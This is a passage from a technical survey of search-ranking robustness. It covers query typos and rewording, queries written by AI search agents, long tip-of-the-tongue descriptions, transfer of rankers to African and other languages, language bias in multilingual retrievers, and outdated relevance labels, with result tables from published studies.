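| None | 0 | 0.480 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 43 | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.495 |
| One word replaced by a dictionary synonym | 16 | 0.349 | 0.447 | 0.545 |
| Query reworded by a paraphrasing model | 26 | 0.472 | 0.640 | 0.705 |
| Two words swapped | 43 | 0.480 | 0.635 | 0.697 |
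| Words such as "what" and "is" removed | 37 | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.687 |

The synonym row understates the damage because it averages over all 43 queries, 27 of which stayed the same. On the 16 that changed, the average drop was about 42 points for monoT5 (15.5 × 43 / 16) and 35 for BM25. Some of this drop may come from poor synonyms. One change that passed the check replaced "durable medical equipment", a fixed term in American health insurance, with "long lasting medical equipment". Queries rewritten by the paraphrasing model, which was trained on pairs of Quora questions, did not lower monoT5's score.

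Across all ten methods and seven rankers, the valid changes lowered scores by about 20%. When BM25 searched with the original query and only the re-ranker received the changed one, the loss was 9%, so more than half of the loss came from the first stage. Missing relevance judgments don't explain the loss, since the top ten contained slightly more judged documents after the changes than before.

Changing the word order of queries made almost no difference on average, but it can lower scores on individual queries. BERT's score for "right pelvic pain causes" dropped by 46% when the query became "causes pelvic pain right".

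Turning questions into keywords by removing the question words lowered monoT5's score by only 1.3 points. On ANTIQUE, a set of 200 longer questions, the BERT cross-encoder's score fell from 0.421 to 0.383, while BM25's fell only from 0.229 to 0.227. Rankers trained on questions seem to work slightly better with questions, but a typo has a much larger effect.

### Queries written by AI agents

An AI agent with access to a search engine usually writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the queries that small open agents wrote while answering questions from MS MARCO and two other datasets. About 5% of the agents' queries contained a spelling error, compared with 16% of the original human queries. Question words such as "what" and "how" were 25–50% less frequent in the agents' queries. On MS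 MARCO, agent and human queries were about the same length, 6 to 7 words. The agents also repeated words more, partly because they often wrote several queries for one question.

Queries in real traffic are similar in length. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to a research search service in the second half of 2025. Queries averaged 7.6 words in fact-finding sessions, which made up 89% of the sessions classified, and 12.7 words in sessions that called for analysis. On average, 54% of the words an agent added to a query had appeared in documents it had already received. A new ranker can therefore change later queries by changing what the agent reads. Agents also leave no clicks, so their searches don't produce the labels that search companies infer from human behaviour.

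Training on typos helps little with such queries, but their form can still differ from that of the queries a ranker was trained on. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 830 questions that require many searches, over a fixed collection of 2.8 million web passages. The agents tended to write strings of keywords, numbers and quoted phrases, such as `"61,880" football attendance`. The table shows results with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as the agent. Recall is the share of a question's evidence documents that its searches together found.

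| Retriever | Recall | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.616 | 57.2% |
| ColBERT-v2 | 0.552 | 52.1% |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.545 | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.470 | 41.7% |
| RepLLaMA | 0.449 | 40.6% |

Qwen3-Embedding and RepLLaMA, dense retrievers with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse than SPLADE and ColBERT-v2 (the successor to ColBERT), which are built on the far smaller BERT. The BM25 formula ignores quotation marks, so BM25's advantage presumably comes from rare words and numbers that must match exactly. With another agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, BM25 matched SPLADE and ColBERT-v2 in recall but led to slightly fewer correct answers. The two large dense retrievers trailed with both agents.

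These comparisons use the same documents but not the same queries, since each agent reacts to what it finds. BM25's lead also depends on short passages. On whole web pages, its recall with gpt-oss-20b was only 0.366 at the default settings. Settings that penalise long pages more raised it to 0.647, but the researchers chose those settings using the test questions.

Meng and colleagues then had a language model rewrite each agent query as a question before the search. One version used only the query, while the other also used the agent's latest reasoning, which describes what the agent is looking for. The table gives recall.

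| Retriever | Agent's own query | Question written from the query | Question written from query and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.616 | 0.593 | 0.583 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.545 | 0.550 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.470 | 0.457 | 0.507 |

Given only the football query, the language model produced "What is the football attendance number 61,880?", which misses the point. When it also had the reasoning, it asked which match had that attendance. Meng and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between agent queries and training questions severely limits learned rankers. Their results support a weaker claim, because rewriting the query as a question gained almost nothing until the reasoning added information. Testing a keyword query with the same added information would show whether the form matters at all.

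Rewriting lowers BM25's recall, so it makes sense to rewrite queries only for the stages that benefit. Rank1, a re-ranker that writes out its reasoning before it scores a passage, treated the separate keywords "radiation" and "protein" as a single term. When SPLADE searched with the agent's own query and Rank1 was given the rewritten question, correct answers rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Adding monoT5 to BM25 without rewriting gave 68.9% correct answers, so re-ranking helped more than rewriting did.

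### Long descriptions

People often write long queries when they describe something whose name they have forgotten, and they also tend to be wordy when they talk to a voice assistant. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* reported as early as 2019 that a BERT re-ranker failed to capture the context of long queries.

Ghosh, David and Chatterjee (2026), in *Reproduction Beyond Benchmarks*, tested two late-interaction models, ColBERT-v2 and ConstBERT, on such descriptions. ConstBERT saves space by compressing every document into exactly 32 vectors. Both models use ColBERT's scoring rule, MaxSim, which sums the best token matches. The test used the 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track at TREC, with 622 queries over 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. The median query has 121 words, compared with six in MS MARCO.

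| Ranker | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | Tip of the tongue, MRR@10 | Tip of the tongue, recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERT-v2 | 39.2% | 5.7% | 28.9% |
| ConstBERT | 39.0% | 4.3% | 25.7% |

ColBERT-v2 scored an average nDCG@10 of 48.6% on 13 BEIR datasets, close to its published average of 50.0%. Ghosh and colleagues therefore argue that changes in topic and changes in query structure are separate problems, and that late interaction handles only the first.

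ConstBERT's results depended heavily on the software used to search the vectors. With PLAID, a search engine designed for ColBERT, it scored at most 31.1% on MS MARCO and 0.9% on the long queries. The table shows its higher scores with another library, FAISS. On BEIR, PLAID did better, averaging 37.4% against 29.3% for FAISS, but both were far below the published 46.8%. ConstBERT's BEIR results therefore reflect the search settings more than the model.

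### Is the scoring rule to blame?

Ghosh and colleagues attribute the collapse to MaxSim, which gives every query token the same weight, whereas BM25 gives common words little weight. They estimate that up to 70% of the words in these queries are filler such as "I think it was". Their main evidence comes from testing ConstBERT again on shortened queries. It scored 2.09% with the first 10 words and 4.32% with 20. With 40, 60, 80, 100 and 121 words, it scored exactly 4.27%, and recall and nDCG were also identical across these lengths. They interpret this as a saturation of the scoring rule, with the extra words adding only noise.

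A simpler explanation for the plateau is that the encoder cuts every query off at 32 tokens, as stated in the paper's introduction, so the model received the same input for all five longer versions. If the extra words had added noise, the scores would have changed at least slightly. The plateau therefore doesn't show how MaxSim handles queries longer than 32 tokens.

The cut could do much of the damage by itself. One test query describes an old comedy in which two people in a horse costume escape on a bicycle. Its first 25 words mention Facebook and Charlie Chaplin, but neither the horse nor the bicycle. (The film is *Another Fine Mess*, with Laurel and Hardy.)

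Queries in BEIR's ArguAna dataset are even longer, yet ColBERT-v2's published score on it is 46.3%. Ghosh and colleagues obtained 33.5%, by far their largest shortfall with this model. If they cut the queries at 32 tokens and the original evaluation didn't, that would explain the difference. It would also mean that MaxSim can handle long queries, at least when they contain little filler.

They also scored 100 of the tip-of-the-tongue queries against every article instead of using approximate search. ConstBERT reached only 5.1%, so approximate search isn't the main reason for its collapse. But this check used the same shortened queries and the same vectors, so it can't show that the scoring rule is the cause. They didn't run this check for ColBERT-v2.

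Filler could still do harm within the first 32 tokens. Only differences between documents affect a ranking, so a filler word that matches every article equally well is harmless. But suppose the right article leads a competitor by 0.1 on each of five informative tokens, or 0.5 in total, and each of 20 filler tokens adds a random difference with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these differences are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √20 × 0.1, or about 0.45, and the competitor wins about one time in eight. With millions of competitors, that would matter a great deal. Ghosh and colleagues didn't measure how much the filler similarities vary, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

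Many other things changed along with the length. The searcher wants one particular article and may misremember it. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track*, Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026) report that 300 of the 622 test queries were written by language models instructed to make the answer hard for search engines to find. The documents are whole Wikipedia articles instead of short web passages.

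BM25 also does poorly on this test. Ghosh and colleagues write that word matching isn't sensitive to query structure the way learned rankers are, but the only result they report for BM25 is a recall of 23.9%, lower than either model's. However, their BM25 was weak. Arguello and colleagues ran BM25 on the same queries and articles with two packages, Anserini and PyTerrier.

| Ranker | nDCG@10 | Recall@1000 |
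|---|---|---|
| ColBERT-v2 | 0.061 | 0.289 |
| ConstBERT | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| BM25, Anserini | 0.076 | 0.275 |
| BM25, PyTerrier | 0.122 | 0.486 |

A good BM25 therefore clearly beats ColBERT-v2 here, although it trailed by about 20 points on MS MARCO. The learned rankers lost more than word matching did. But BM25 uses every word of the query, so its advantage may come from the 90 or so words that the other two never received. The organisers' own dense retriever scored only 0.019. If it used one vector per text, as dense retrievers usually do, then rankers without MaxSim also do very badly here.

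Ghosh and colleagues trained both models further on the track's 143 training queries. ColBERT-v2's MRR@10 fell from 5.7% to 4.0% and ConstBERT's from 4.3% to 4.0%, averaged over three runs. With 428 queries, the scores still fell by 16–17%. They conclude that no amount of training can overcome the scoring rule. But all 428 queries are about films, while the test covers 53 kinds of thing, including cheeses and clouds. The training set is also small. Xin and Abouelseoud's cross-encoder needed about 1,000 training pairs before it improved on search queries. If the queries were also cut short during training, the models learned to match articles to only the openings of stories.

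A direct test would keep these queries and articles and change one thing at a time. Raising the 32-token limit, with suitable training, would show how much the missing words matter, and adding learned weights to MaxSim would do the same for the filler.

### Rewriting long queries

Typo training and character-level encoders can't recover words that the encoder never receives. A language model could solve this by condensing the story into a short query that keeps the horse costume and the bicycle. The TREC results suggest that this works, though the overview names the submitted systems without describing them. One called webis-bm25-gpt-oss had the right article among its first 1,000 results for 76% of the queries, against 49% for the better BM25 baseline. Reordering the same 1,000 articles can't raise that figure, so the language model probably changed the query. The best system reached 91%,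 with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.626, so most of these descriptions contain enough information to find the article.

Part of the gain may come from the language model's memory. A model that recognises the film can put its title into the query, and the search then only has to look up a name. That would not work for a company's private documents, where the model has to rely on the details in the description.

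## Does ranking skill carry over to new languages?

A ranker trained only on English labels can rank documents in another language, but how well it does so depends heavily on how much text in that language its base model was trained on. In early tests, such rankers did far worse than BM25 in Swahili and Telugu. Current multilingual models do much better, but a re-ranker that is strong in English can still make results worse on Hausa or Somali passages.

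### How English labels can help in Swahili

Multilingual BERT, or mBERT, is a version of BERT pretrained on Wikipedia articles in about a hundred languages, using one network and one shared vocabulary of tokens. During pretraining, it learns to predict hidden words. The Swahili word "mto" and the English word "river" both occur near words for water and bridges, and some tokens, such as "Nairobi" or "1963", are the same in both languages. Texts with similar meanings therefore tend to get similar vectors, even across languages. Training on English labels then moves the vectors of questions closer to those of their answers. The same weights process Swahili, so much of this can carry over without any Swahili labels.

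The models' representations of different languages are not perfectly aligned. *When Does Mixing Help?* (2026) reports that adding English to a Chinese query improved retrieval of Chinese documents by 1.72 points, while adding Chinese to an English query worsened retrieval of English documents. English was the most helpful language to add across the 13 languages in the study, probably because the models represent it best.

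Transfer is harder when the model's vocabulary fits a language poorly. In Swahili, "when they arrive" is one word, "watakapofika". A vocabulary built mainly from larger languages will probably split it into fragments that carry little meaning, as it would a misspelled English word. In a script that was rare in pretraining, most words are split into small pieces, and BERT replaces characters missing from its vocabulary with an "unknown" token. Transliteration causes a related problem. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and "mausam" (weather) shares no tokens with the same word in Hindi's own script. A model can connect the two only if its training text contained both spellings.

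If a language is missing only from the relevance labels, pretraining can still link its words to English ones. If it is also missing from the pretraining text, the ranker can use little except names, numbers and borrowed words.

### Mr. TyDi and MIRACL

*Mr. TyDi* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested transfer with questions in 11 languages, each searched against Wikipedia in the same language. Annotators wrote the questions after seeing the first 100 characters of an article. The ranker was mDPR, a version of DPR built on mBERT and trained on the English dataset Natural Questions. The table gives MRR@100, which is like MRR@10 but is calculated over the first 100 results.

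| Language | Passages | BM25 | mDPR | BM25 and mDPR combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.9 million | 0.151 | 0.162 | 0.284 |
| Japanese | 7.0 million | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.355 |
| Arabic | 2.1 million | 0.367 | 0.260 | 0.491 |
| Finnish | 1.9 million | 0.288 | 0.113 | 0.365 |
| Thai | 0.57 million | 0.417 | 0.135 | 0.492 |
| Telugu | 0.55 million | 0.424 | 0.106 | 0.420 |
| Swahili | 0.14 million | 0.396 | 0.073 | 0.405 |
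| Average of all 11 | | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.417 |

Even in English, mDPR barely beat BM25, although DPR had beaten it easily on Natural Questions. Both datasets use Wikipedia, so the difference probably lies in the questions, which must also explain some of mDPR's weakness in other languages. But mDPR trailed BM25 by 32 points in Swahili, far more than we would expect from the English result. The exact effect of language is uncertain, because the English collection is 240 times as large as the Swahili one and therefore harder to search.

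BM25 also uses some knowledge of most of the languages, because the search software had rules for splitting and simplifying words in nine of the 11. For Swahili and Telugu, the software only split the text at spaces, yet BM25 beat mDPR by the most in these two languages.

A weak ranker can still improve results when combined with a stronger one. Adding mDPR's scores to BM25's gave a significant improvement in every language except Swahili and Telugu. In Thai, the gain was 18%, even though mDPR alone reached only a third of BM25's score. In Arabic, Japanese and Korean, when the right passage was in the top 100, mDPR ranked it about as high as BM25 did. mDPR scored lower mainly because it left more of the right passages out of the top 100.

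*Making a MIRACL* (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 18 languages, with about 77,000 queries and over 700,000 labels by native speakers. For each query, the assessors judged ten passages chosen by an ensemble of BM25, mDPR and a multilingual ColBERT. This time mDPR had been trained on MS MARCO. For a competition, the organisers kept two "surprise" languages, German and Yoruba, secret until two weeks before the deadline and released no training labels for them. The table shows nDCG@10 on the development queries.

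| Language | BM25 | mDPR, English labels | mDPR, native labels | Native training queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.351 | 0.394 | 0.413 | 2,863 |
| Spanish | 0.319 | 0.478 | 0.409 | 2,162 |
| French | 0.183 | 0.435 | 0.376 | 1,143 |
| Hindi | 0.458 | 0.383 | 0.458 | 1,169 |
| Thai | 0.484 | 0.358 | 0.628 | 2,972 |
| Telugu | 0.494 | 0.356 | 0.781 | 3,452 |
| Swahili | 0.383 | 0.299 | 0.644 | 1,901 |
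| German | 0.226 | 0.490 | | none |
| Yoruba | 0.406 | 0.396 | | none |

Trained with English labels, mDPR scored more than twice as high as BM25 in German but no higher in Yoruba. German has one of the largest Wikipedias of the 18 languages and Yoruba has the smallest, so the amount of pretraining text is a likely reason. BM25 also did unusually badly in German, French and Chinese, which makes mDPR look better by comparison in those languages.

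The dense retriever mContriever provides more direct evidence about pretraining. Before training on MS MARCO, it had an extra round of pretraining on web text that contained no Persian, Hindi or Yoruba. It scored higher than mDPR in Swahili (0.560 to 0.299) and Telugu (0.528 to 0.356), but lower in Persian (0.215 to 0.480) and Hindi (0.286 to 0.383). Neither model was trained on relevance labels in any of these languages, so a lack of labels can't explain the reversal. Yoruba doesn't fit the pattern, since mContriever scored slightly higher there.

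How closely two languages are related seems to matter more for transfer than whether they share a script. When researchers trained mDPR on one MIRACL language and tested it on another, a source from the same branch of a language family transferred best for four of the five targets. Three of the five targets, Bengali, Hindi and Persian, use a different script from every source language in the test.

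The surprise languages also exposed a vocabulary problem. *Extending English IR methods to multi-lingual IR* (2023), a report on one competition entry, describes multilingual versions of SPLADE that did very poorly on German. The versions with a large vocabulary had not trained well, and the one with a small vocabulary lacked German words. Missing words hurt SPLADE especially because it compares texts using the words in its vocabulary.

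### English questions about African news

CIRAL tests how well systems use English questions to find passages in Hausa, Somali, Swahili or Yoruba, taken from African news sites and blogs. Adeyemi et al. (2024) built it because most earlier collections for African languages were synthetic or drew on limited sources. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (Zuo, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compares retrievers and re-rankers on CIRAL, with 80 to 100 questions per language. The scores are nDCG@20. Both re-rankers reorder the top 100 results from BGE-M3, a multilingual dense retriever.

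| System | Hausa | Somali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, translated questions | 0.087 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 0.286 |
| BM25, translated passages | 0.214 | 0.246 | 0.233 | 0.445 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.136 | 0.263 | 0.290 | 0.471 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.388 | 0.351 | 0.402 | 0.425 |
| RankZephyr, original passages | 0.352 | 0.302 | 0.372 | 0.433 |
| RankZephyr, translated passages | 0.464 | 0.454 | 0.448 | 0.540 |
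| GPT-4.1, original passages | 0.467 | 0.453 | 0.485 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4.1, translated passages | 0.490 | 0.481 | 0.498 | 0.576 |

RankZephyr lowered BGE-M3's average from 0.392 to 0.365 when given the original passages, but raised it to 0.477 when given English translations. The questions, candidates and labels were the same in both runs, so the 11-point difference comes from the language of the passages. The true effect may be larger, because the machine translations contain errors. For GPT-4.1, the difference was only 1.8 points.

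The retrievers' results are harder to interpret. NV-Embed-v2, which has 7 billion parameters, officially supports none of the four languages and trails BGE-M3 in three of them. But it is the best retriever in Yoruba, and official language coverage can't explain that.

Adeyemi, Oladipo and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Reranking with Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether a re-ranker does better when the question and passage are in the same language. For Swahili passages, GPT-4 scored 0.299 with English questions, 0.301 with Google's Swahili translations of them and 0.356 with its own translations. It scored 0.369 when both questions and passages were in English. GPT-4's better results with its own translations are surprising, because Google's were much closer to human ones. However, the run with GPT-4's translations merged three rankings, one for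 each of three translation attempts, and merging often improves a ranking by itself.

### Newer embedding models

*AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) tested current embedding models on passage search in nine African languages, including Amharic, Igbo and Zulu, and scored them out of 100.

| Model | Parameters | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 46.3 |
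| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 4 billion | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 8 billion | 68.3 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 50.2 |
| BGE-M3 | under 1 billion | 69.9 |
| Multilingual E5-large-instruct | under 1 billion | 75.7 |
| AfriE5-large-instruct | under 1 billion | 77.7 |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | undisclosed | 83.6 |

Larger models in the Qwen3 family do much better, but the 8-billion-parameter model still trails BGE-M3 and the multilingual E5 model, which are less than an eighth of its size. As on BRIGHT, training data can matter more than size. The test comes from Belebele, a set of only 488 passages translated into many languages, so high scores don't guarantee good results in a collection of a million passages. Belebele is also public, so models may have been trained on it.

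### Translation or native labels?

One remedy is to translate the training data. In *mMARCO*, Bonifacio, Jeronymo and colleagues (2021) used machine translation to produce versions of MS MARCO in 13 languages. Multilingual models trained on these did better on Mr. TyDi than models trained on the English original, and better translations were associated with better retrieval. The gain can be tiny for a language that pretraining already covers well. *Datasets for Multilingual Answer Sentence Selection* (2024) reports that in Italian, a model trained on mMARCO had a mean average precision (a score that rewards placing relevant passages early) of 0.687, against 0.682 for one trained on English MS MARCO. The test queries came from the same machine translation, which if anything should have favoured the model trained on mMARCO.

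Translated data can help even when it isn't about search. To make AfriE5, Uemura and colleagues took English sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other and translated them into the nine languages. They discarded poor translations and used a re-ranker's scores as an extra training signal. AfriE5 scored 2 points higher than the E5 model they started from, and 1.3 points higher on a larger set of retrieval tests covering 31 languages, most of them absent from the new data.

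Translating the query at search time is simpler, since it leaves the collection and the ranker unchanged. But it delays every search, and a short query gives the translator little context. On CIRAL, BM25 averaged 0.146 with translated questions and 0.285 with translated passages. In Swahili, BM25 scored only 0.130 even though Google's translations matched the human ones very closely, so poor translation isn't the main cause of the low score there. The passages probably use different words or word forms from the questions. On European newspaper articles, Zuo and colleagues found almost no difference on average between translating the queries and translating the documents.

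Translating the documents takes more work, since CIRAL's Swahili collection alone has 949,000 passages, but it can be worthwhile for a small collection. In the MIRACL competition, the entry that failed with SPLADE on German translated the Yoruba data into English, searched there and reached an nDCG@10 of 0.827, compared with 0.561 for the best of MIRACL's own baselines.

Even a small number of native-language labels can greatly improve a ranker. mDPR scored 34.5 points higher on MIRACL in Swahili when trained on 1,901 Swahili queries instead of MS MARCO's half a million English ones, and the gain in Telugu was 42.5 points. Little of this gain comes from the native queries also matching the test in style and in their use of Wikipedia, because the same kind of labels added only 2 points in English.

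In Spanish and French, the natively trained mDPR did worse than the English-trained one. The test labels may be partly responsible. The English-trained mDPR was part of the ensemble that chose which passages the assessors judged, and the natively trained models were not, so more of their results may be unjudged. Native training improved results in all 11 languages that MIRACL took over from Mr. TyDi, where some labels came from the older dataset, but worsened them in three of the other five.

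The same problem affects the strongest baseline, a combination of BM25 and the English-trained mDPR. It averaged 0.578 over the 16 languages with training data, compared with 0.535 for native training, but both of its parts were used to help choose the judged passages. It is still a sensible first option for anyone without native labels, since it also worked well on Mr. TyDi, where it had no such advantage.

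### Collections in several languages

A company may keep manuals in English, German and Japanese in one index. A ranker then has to compare passages in different languages for the same query, and it may rank passages in some languages higher regardless of relevance.

A dense retriever can rank an irrelevant passage in the query's language above a relevant passage in another language if its vectors record language as well as meaning. Suppose the similarity of two texts is the sum of a meaning score and a language score. For an English query, a relevant Arabic passage scores 0.70 for meaning and 0 for language. An irrelevant English passage scores 0.62 for meaning and 0.10 for language, so it ranks higher with a total of 0.72.

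*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the language preference of 33 retrievers on passages that exist in several languages. For each query, it checked how often the version in the query's language scored above all its translations. It also computed nDCG twice, once with all versions counting equally and once with the query-language version at grade 3 and the others at grade 2. The results below are percentages on XQuAD, which has 12 languages.

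| Retriever | Prefers the query's language | nDCG@20, all versions equal | nDCG@20, query's language graded higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 98.8 | 23.3 | 37.8 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 99.9 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 76.5 | 92.4 | 91.1 |
| pplx-embed-v1-4b | 51.5 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| llama-nemotron-embed-1b-v2 | 84.1 | 94.6 | 93.9 |

All of these retrievers favor the version in the query's language, returning it more often than the roughly 8% expected from random choice. This preference may be desirable, since people usually want results they can read. Jang and colleagues also found that when a chatbot model was given the right passage in English for a question in another language, it answered less accurately and more often in the wrong language than when the passage was in the question's language.

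A retriever's preference for the query's language does harm when it overrides relevance. Multilingual E5-large almost always ranked text in the query's language first, but it missed many relevant translations, and its score remained low even when the measure rewarded the right language. The Nemotron model did well on both language and relevance, so a retriever can favour the user's language and still find relevant text in others.

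*LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) isolates the harmful part of language preference by retrieving 20 documents for each query, removing the correct ones in every language and counting the languages of the rest. If most of the wrong results are in the query's language, relevance can't be the reason. Counts that include correct documents are harder to interpret. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that about 60% of the documents selected by BGE-Reranker were in English or the query's language. This suggests a bias, but the figure also depends on how many good documents exist in each language.

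Training affects how strongly a ranker favours the query's language. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) reports that contrastive training brought the mix of languages in one model's results much closer to the mix in the collection. But Multilingual E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as BM25 did, even though it was good at finding text in other languages when the task required it.

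Other fixes leave the model unchanged. *SHIFT* (2026) uses translated text pairs to estimate how a language changes a vector, then subtracts that difference from the vector of every document in that language. In the example above, the Arabic passage would gain the same 0.10 as the English one and rank first with 0.80. This method requires knowing each document's language and making a new estimate for each embedding model. A simpler option is to take a fixed number of results from each language. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) reports that taking ten Arabic and ten English passages per query raised retrieval accuracy by about 3–5% for BGE-M3 and about 20% for multilingual E5. This option suits a collection in two languages, but with a dozen, most of the results would be weak whenever the answer exists in only one.

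### A new country

The right result for a query can change from one country to another, even if the language stays the same. Someone searching for "emergency number" needs 911 in the United States and 999 in Britain, so a page that is right in one country is wrong in the other. This is concept shift, and even a perfect translation can't correct it. The mix of queries changes too. Zhang and colleagues point out that a question about the cast of *The Bridge on the River Kwai* is less likely in Swahili than in English or Thai. Translated tests, such as XQuAD and Belebele, keep the questions the same and measure only the effect of language. Mr. TyDi and MIRACL also include differences in what people ask.

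Yahoo ran an early test of transfer between countries in 2010. *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview* (Chapelle and Chang, 2011) describes a competition track with 19,944 training queries from the United States and 1,266 from an unnamed Asian country. The task was to rank results for the Asian country, and competitors could choose whether to use the American data. They saw only numerical features of each query and document, such as text-match scores, link counts and click rates, and not the text itself. Of the 700 features, 415 existed for both countries.

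No team clearly beat a ranker trained on the local data alone. Gulin, Kuralenok and Pavlov (2011) report in *Winning The Transfer Learning Track of Yahoo!’s Learning To Rank Challenge* that the winning entry ignored the American data. The third-placed team combined both sets, giving the local one seven times the weight, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the winner's. During development, another team saw slight gains from combining the sets, but these disappeared on the validation set.

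Language and country changed together in this test, so it can't show which made the American labels so unhelpful. The local set was also fairly large for the decision-tree models of the time, with 34,815 labelled documents. Chapelle and Chang suggest that the American labels might have helped if there had been fewer local labels or if the country had been more similar to the United States.

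## What happens as training labels grow old?

Labels can come from the right country and language but the wrong year. MS MARCO first appeared in 2016, and researchers still train rankers on it in 2026. Label staleness is the mismatch between labels from one date and what is relevant later. It is easy to overestimate because old labels can still be correct.

### When is an old label wrong?

Sometimes the labelled page changes or disappears. Suppose an annotator marks a bus company's page as relevant to "airport bus times", and the company later replaces the timetable with an advertisement for coach tours. If the training set contains the timetable's text, the label is still correct and a ranker can learn from it as well as before. If the training set contains only the page's address and someone downloads the page again, the label now applies to the advertisement and is wrong.

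A label becomes false when the right answer changes or when people start to mean something else by a query, even if the training set contains the original text. For example, a page that gives last year's tax return deadline no longer has the right answer. Before 2020, someone who typed "corona" probably wanted the beer, but a few months into 2020 most people wanted news about the virus. Both changes are concept shifts.

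People may also stop asking a question. A page with the starting time of the London 2012 opening ceremony still answers a query about that time, but hardly anyone types the query now. This is a covariate shift, and the label may remain useful because a ranker can learn a general pattern from a query that people no longer type. DPR, for example, learned to find birthplaces from one set of names and could then find them for other names.

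When training uses hard negatives, an outdated label can lower the score of the right page as well as raise the score of the outdated one. For example, last year's page on the tax deadline may still be labelled relevant. This year's page shares almost all its words, so BM25 ranks it high, and because nobody has labelled it, it may be used as a negative.

### Seznam's pool of old labels

The Czech search engine Seznam regularly tests its ranking on about 2,500 queries from the previous three months, and human annotators grade the top ten results for each. When a new sample replaces these queries, their labels join a pool of older ones. Kocián, Náplava and colleagues (2022) warn in *Siamese BERT-based Model for Web Search Relevance Ranking* that labels in the pool may be out of date because pages, current events, the meanings of words or users' expectations have changed.

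Seznam's engineers therefore use old and recent labels differently. A forest of decision trees picks the top ten results using hundreds of features, such as PageRank (a score based on links between pages) and several versions of BM25. The engineers usually train these trees only on a recent part of the pool. They keep the older labels for training models that compare the text of the query with the text of the page, reasoning that text relevance may change more slowly. The scores from those models become features for the trees.

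The split makes sense because a text model mostly learns which wordings go together, while the trees learn how to weigh hundreds of signals, which change as engineers add features and switch off old systems. Text models also need more data. The dataset that Seznam released has 1.43 million labelled pairs for text models and 97,386 for the trees.

A new text model improved the live search engine by 3.8%. But Kocián and colleagues don't compare trees trained on recent labels with trees trained on the whole pool, so we can't tell how much harm the old labels would have done. Some old labels may also be paired with newer text than the annotators read. Some pages in the dataset are empty because they were missing from the index when the team exported the dataset, which suggests that the export used each page's text at that time.

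### Fresh clicks for breaking news

For news, labels from the previous three months are too old. *Refining Recency Search Results with User Click Feedback* (Moon, Chu and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of the query "giant squid in California", which appeared in a search engine's logs on February 1, 2010, when anglers were catching the animals off the coast, and disappeared two days later. The top four results included a Fox News story, a Wikipedia article about a band called Giant Squid, and, in fourth place, a YouTube video. At first, people clicked on all four at similar rates, but the video ended up with the most clicks. Editors could hardly have predicted this, and the query disappeared before they could have labelled much.

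People click more on whatever comes first, so the researchers shuffled the top four results at random for a small share of searches. They used three days of these clicks to train a model to predict how often people would click each page if it came first. They then tested several versions on three later days. Because of the shuffling, the page that a version preferred was on top in about a quarter of the searches, and the researchers used only those searches to score it. They multiplied the click rates in the table by a constant to hide the true figures.

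| How the top four results were ordered | Click rate in first place | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ranker trained on editors' labels | 0.770 | |
| Click counts for each query and page, updated during the test | 0.872 | 13.3% |
| Model trained on earlier clicks, then left unchanged | 0.877 | 13.9% |
| The same model, updated every five minutes | 0.901 | 17.0% |

The test measured clicks, which gave the models trained on clicks an advantage over the one trained on editors' labels. The last two rows give a better estimate of the benefit of freshness, since both versions started from the same clicks. Updating the model raised its click rate by 2.7%, so most of the total gain came from using clicks instead of editors' labels.

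Clicks also can't provide a label for every query. More than half of the time-sensitive queries occurred only once in the week of the experiment, so the model had to rely on what it had learned from other queries.

### Old MS MARCO labels on new pages

The organisers of a research dataset usually have no stream of fresh clicks, so when they update the documents, they must either carry over the old labels or pay for new ones. The TREC Deep Learning track faced this choice in 2021, when it replaced the MS MARCO collection with a newer and much larger one.

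Bing had extracted the original passages between January 2016 and February 2018. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning Track* (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.2 million of the 3.5 million source pages still existed when the organisers downloaded them in March 2018. For the new collection, the organisers found content for 2.7 million of these and added 9.2 million other pages. They moved each document label to whatever page was now at the same address. For passage labels, they also required the new passage to be similar enough to the old one. That check removes labels whose text has gone, but it keeps a label if the text is unchanged, even when the answer is out of date.

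The organisers then looked at labelled pairs that NIST's assessors had also judged. The assessors considered 7% of the labelled documents irrelevant in 2021, compared with 24% in 2020, before the update. Craswell and colleagues suggest that cleaner page text explains the improvement. The assessors also judged that 41% of the labelled passages did not answer the query in 2021, compared with 33% in 2020. The 2021 figure is based on only 46 passages, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

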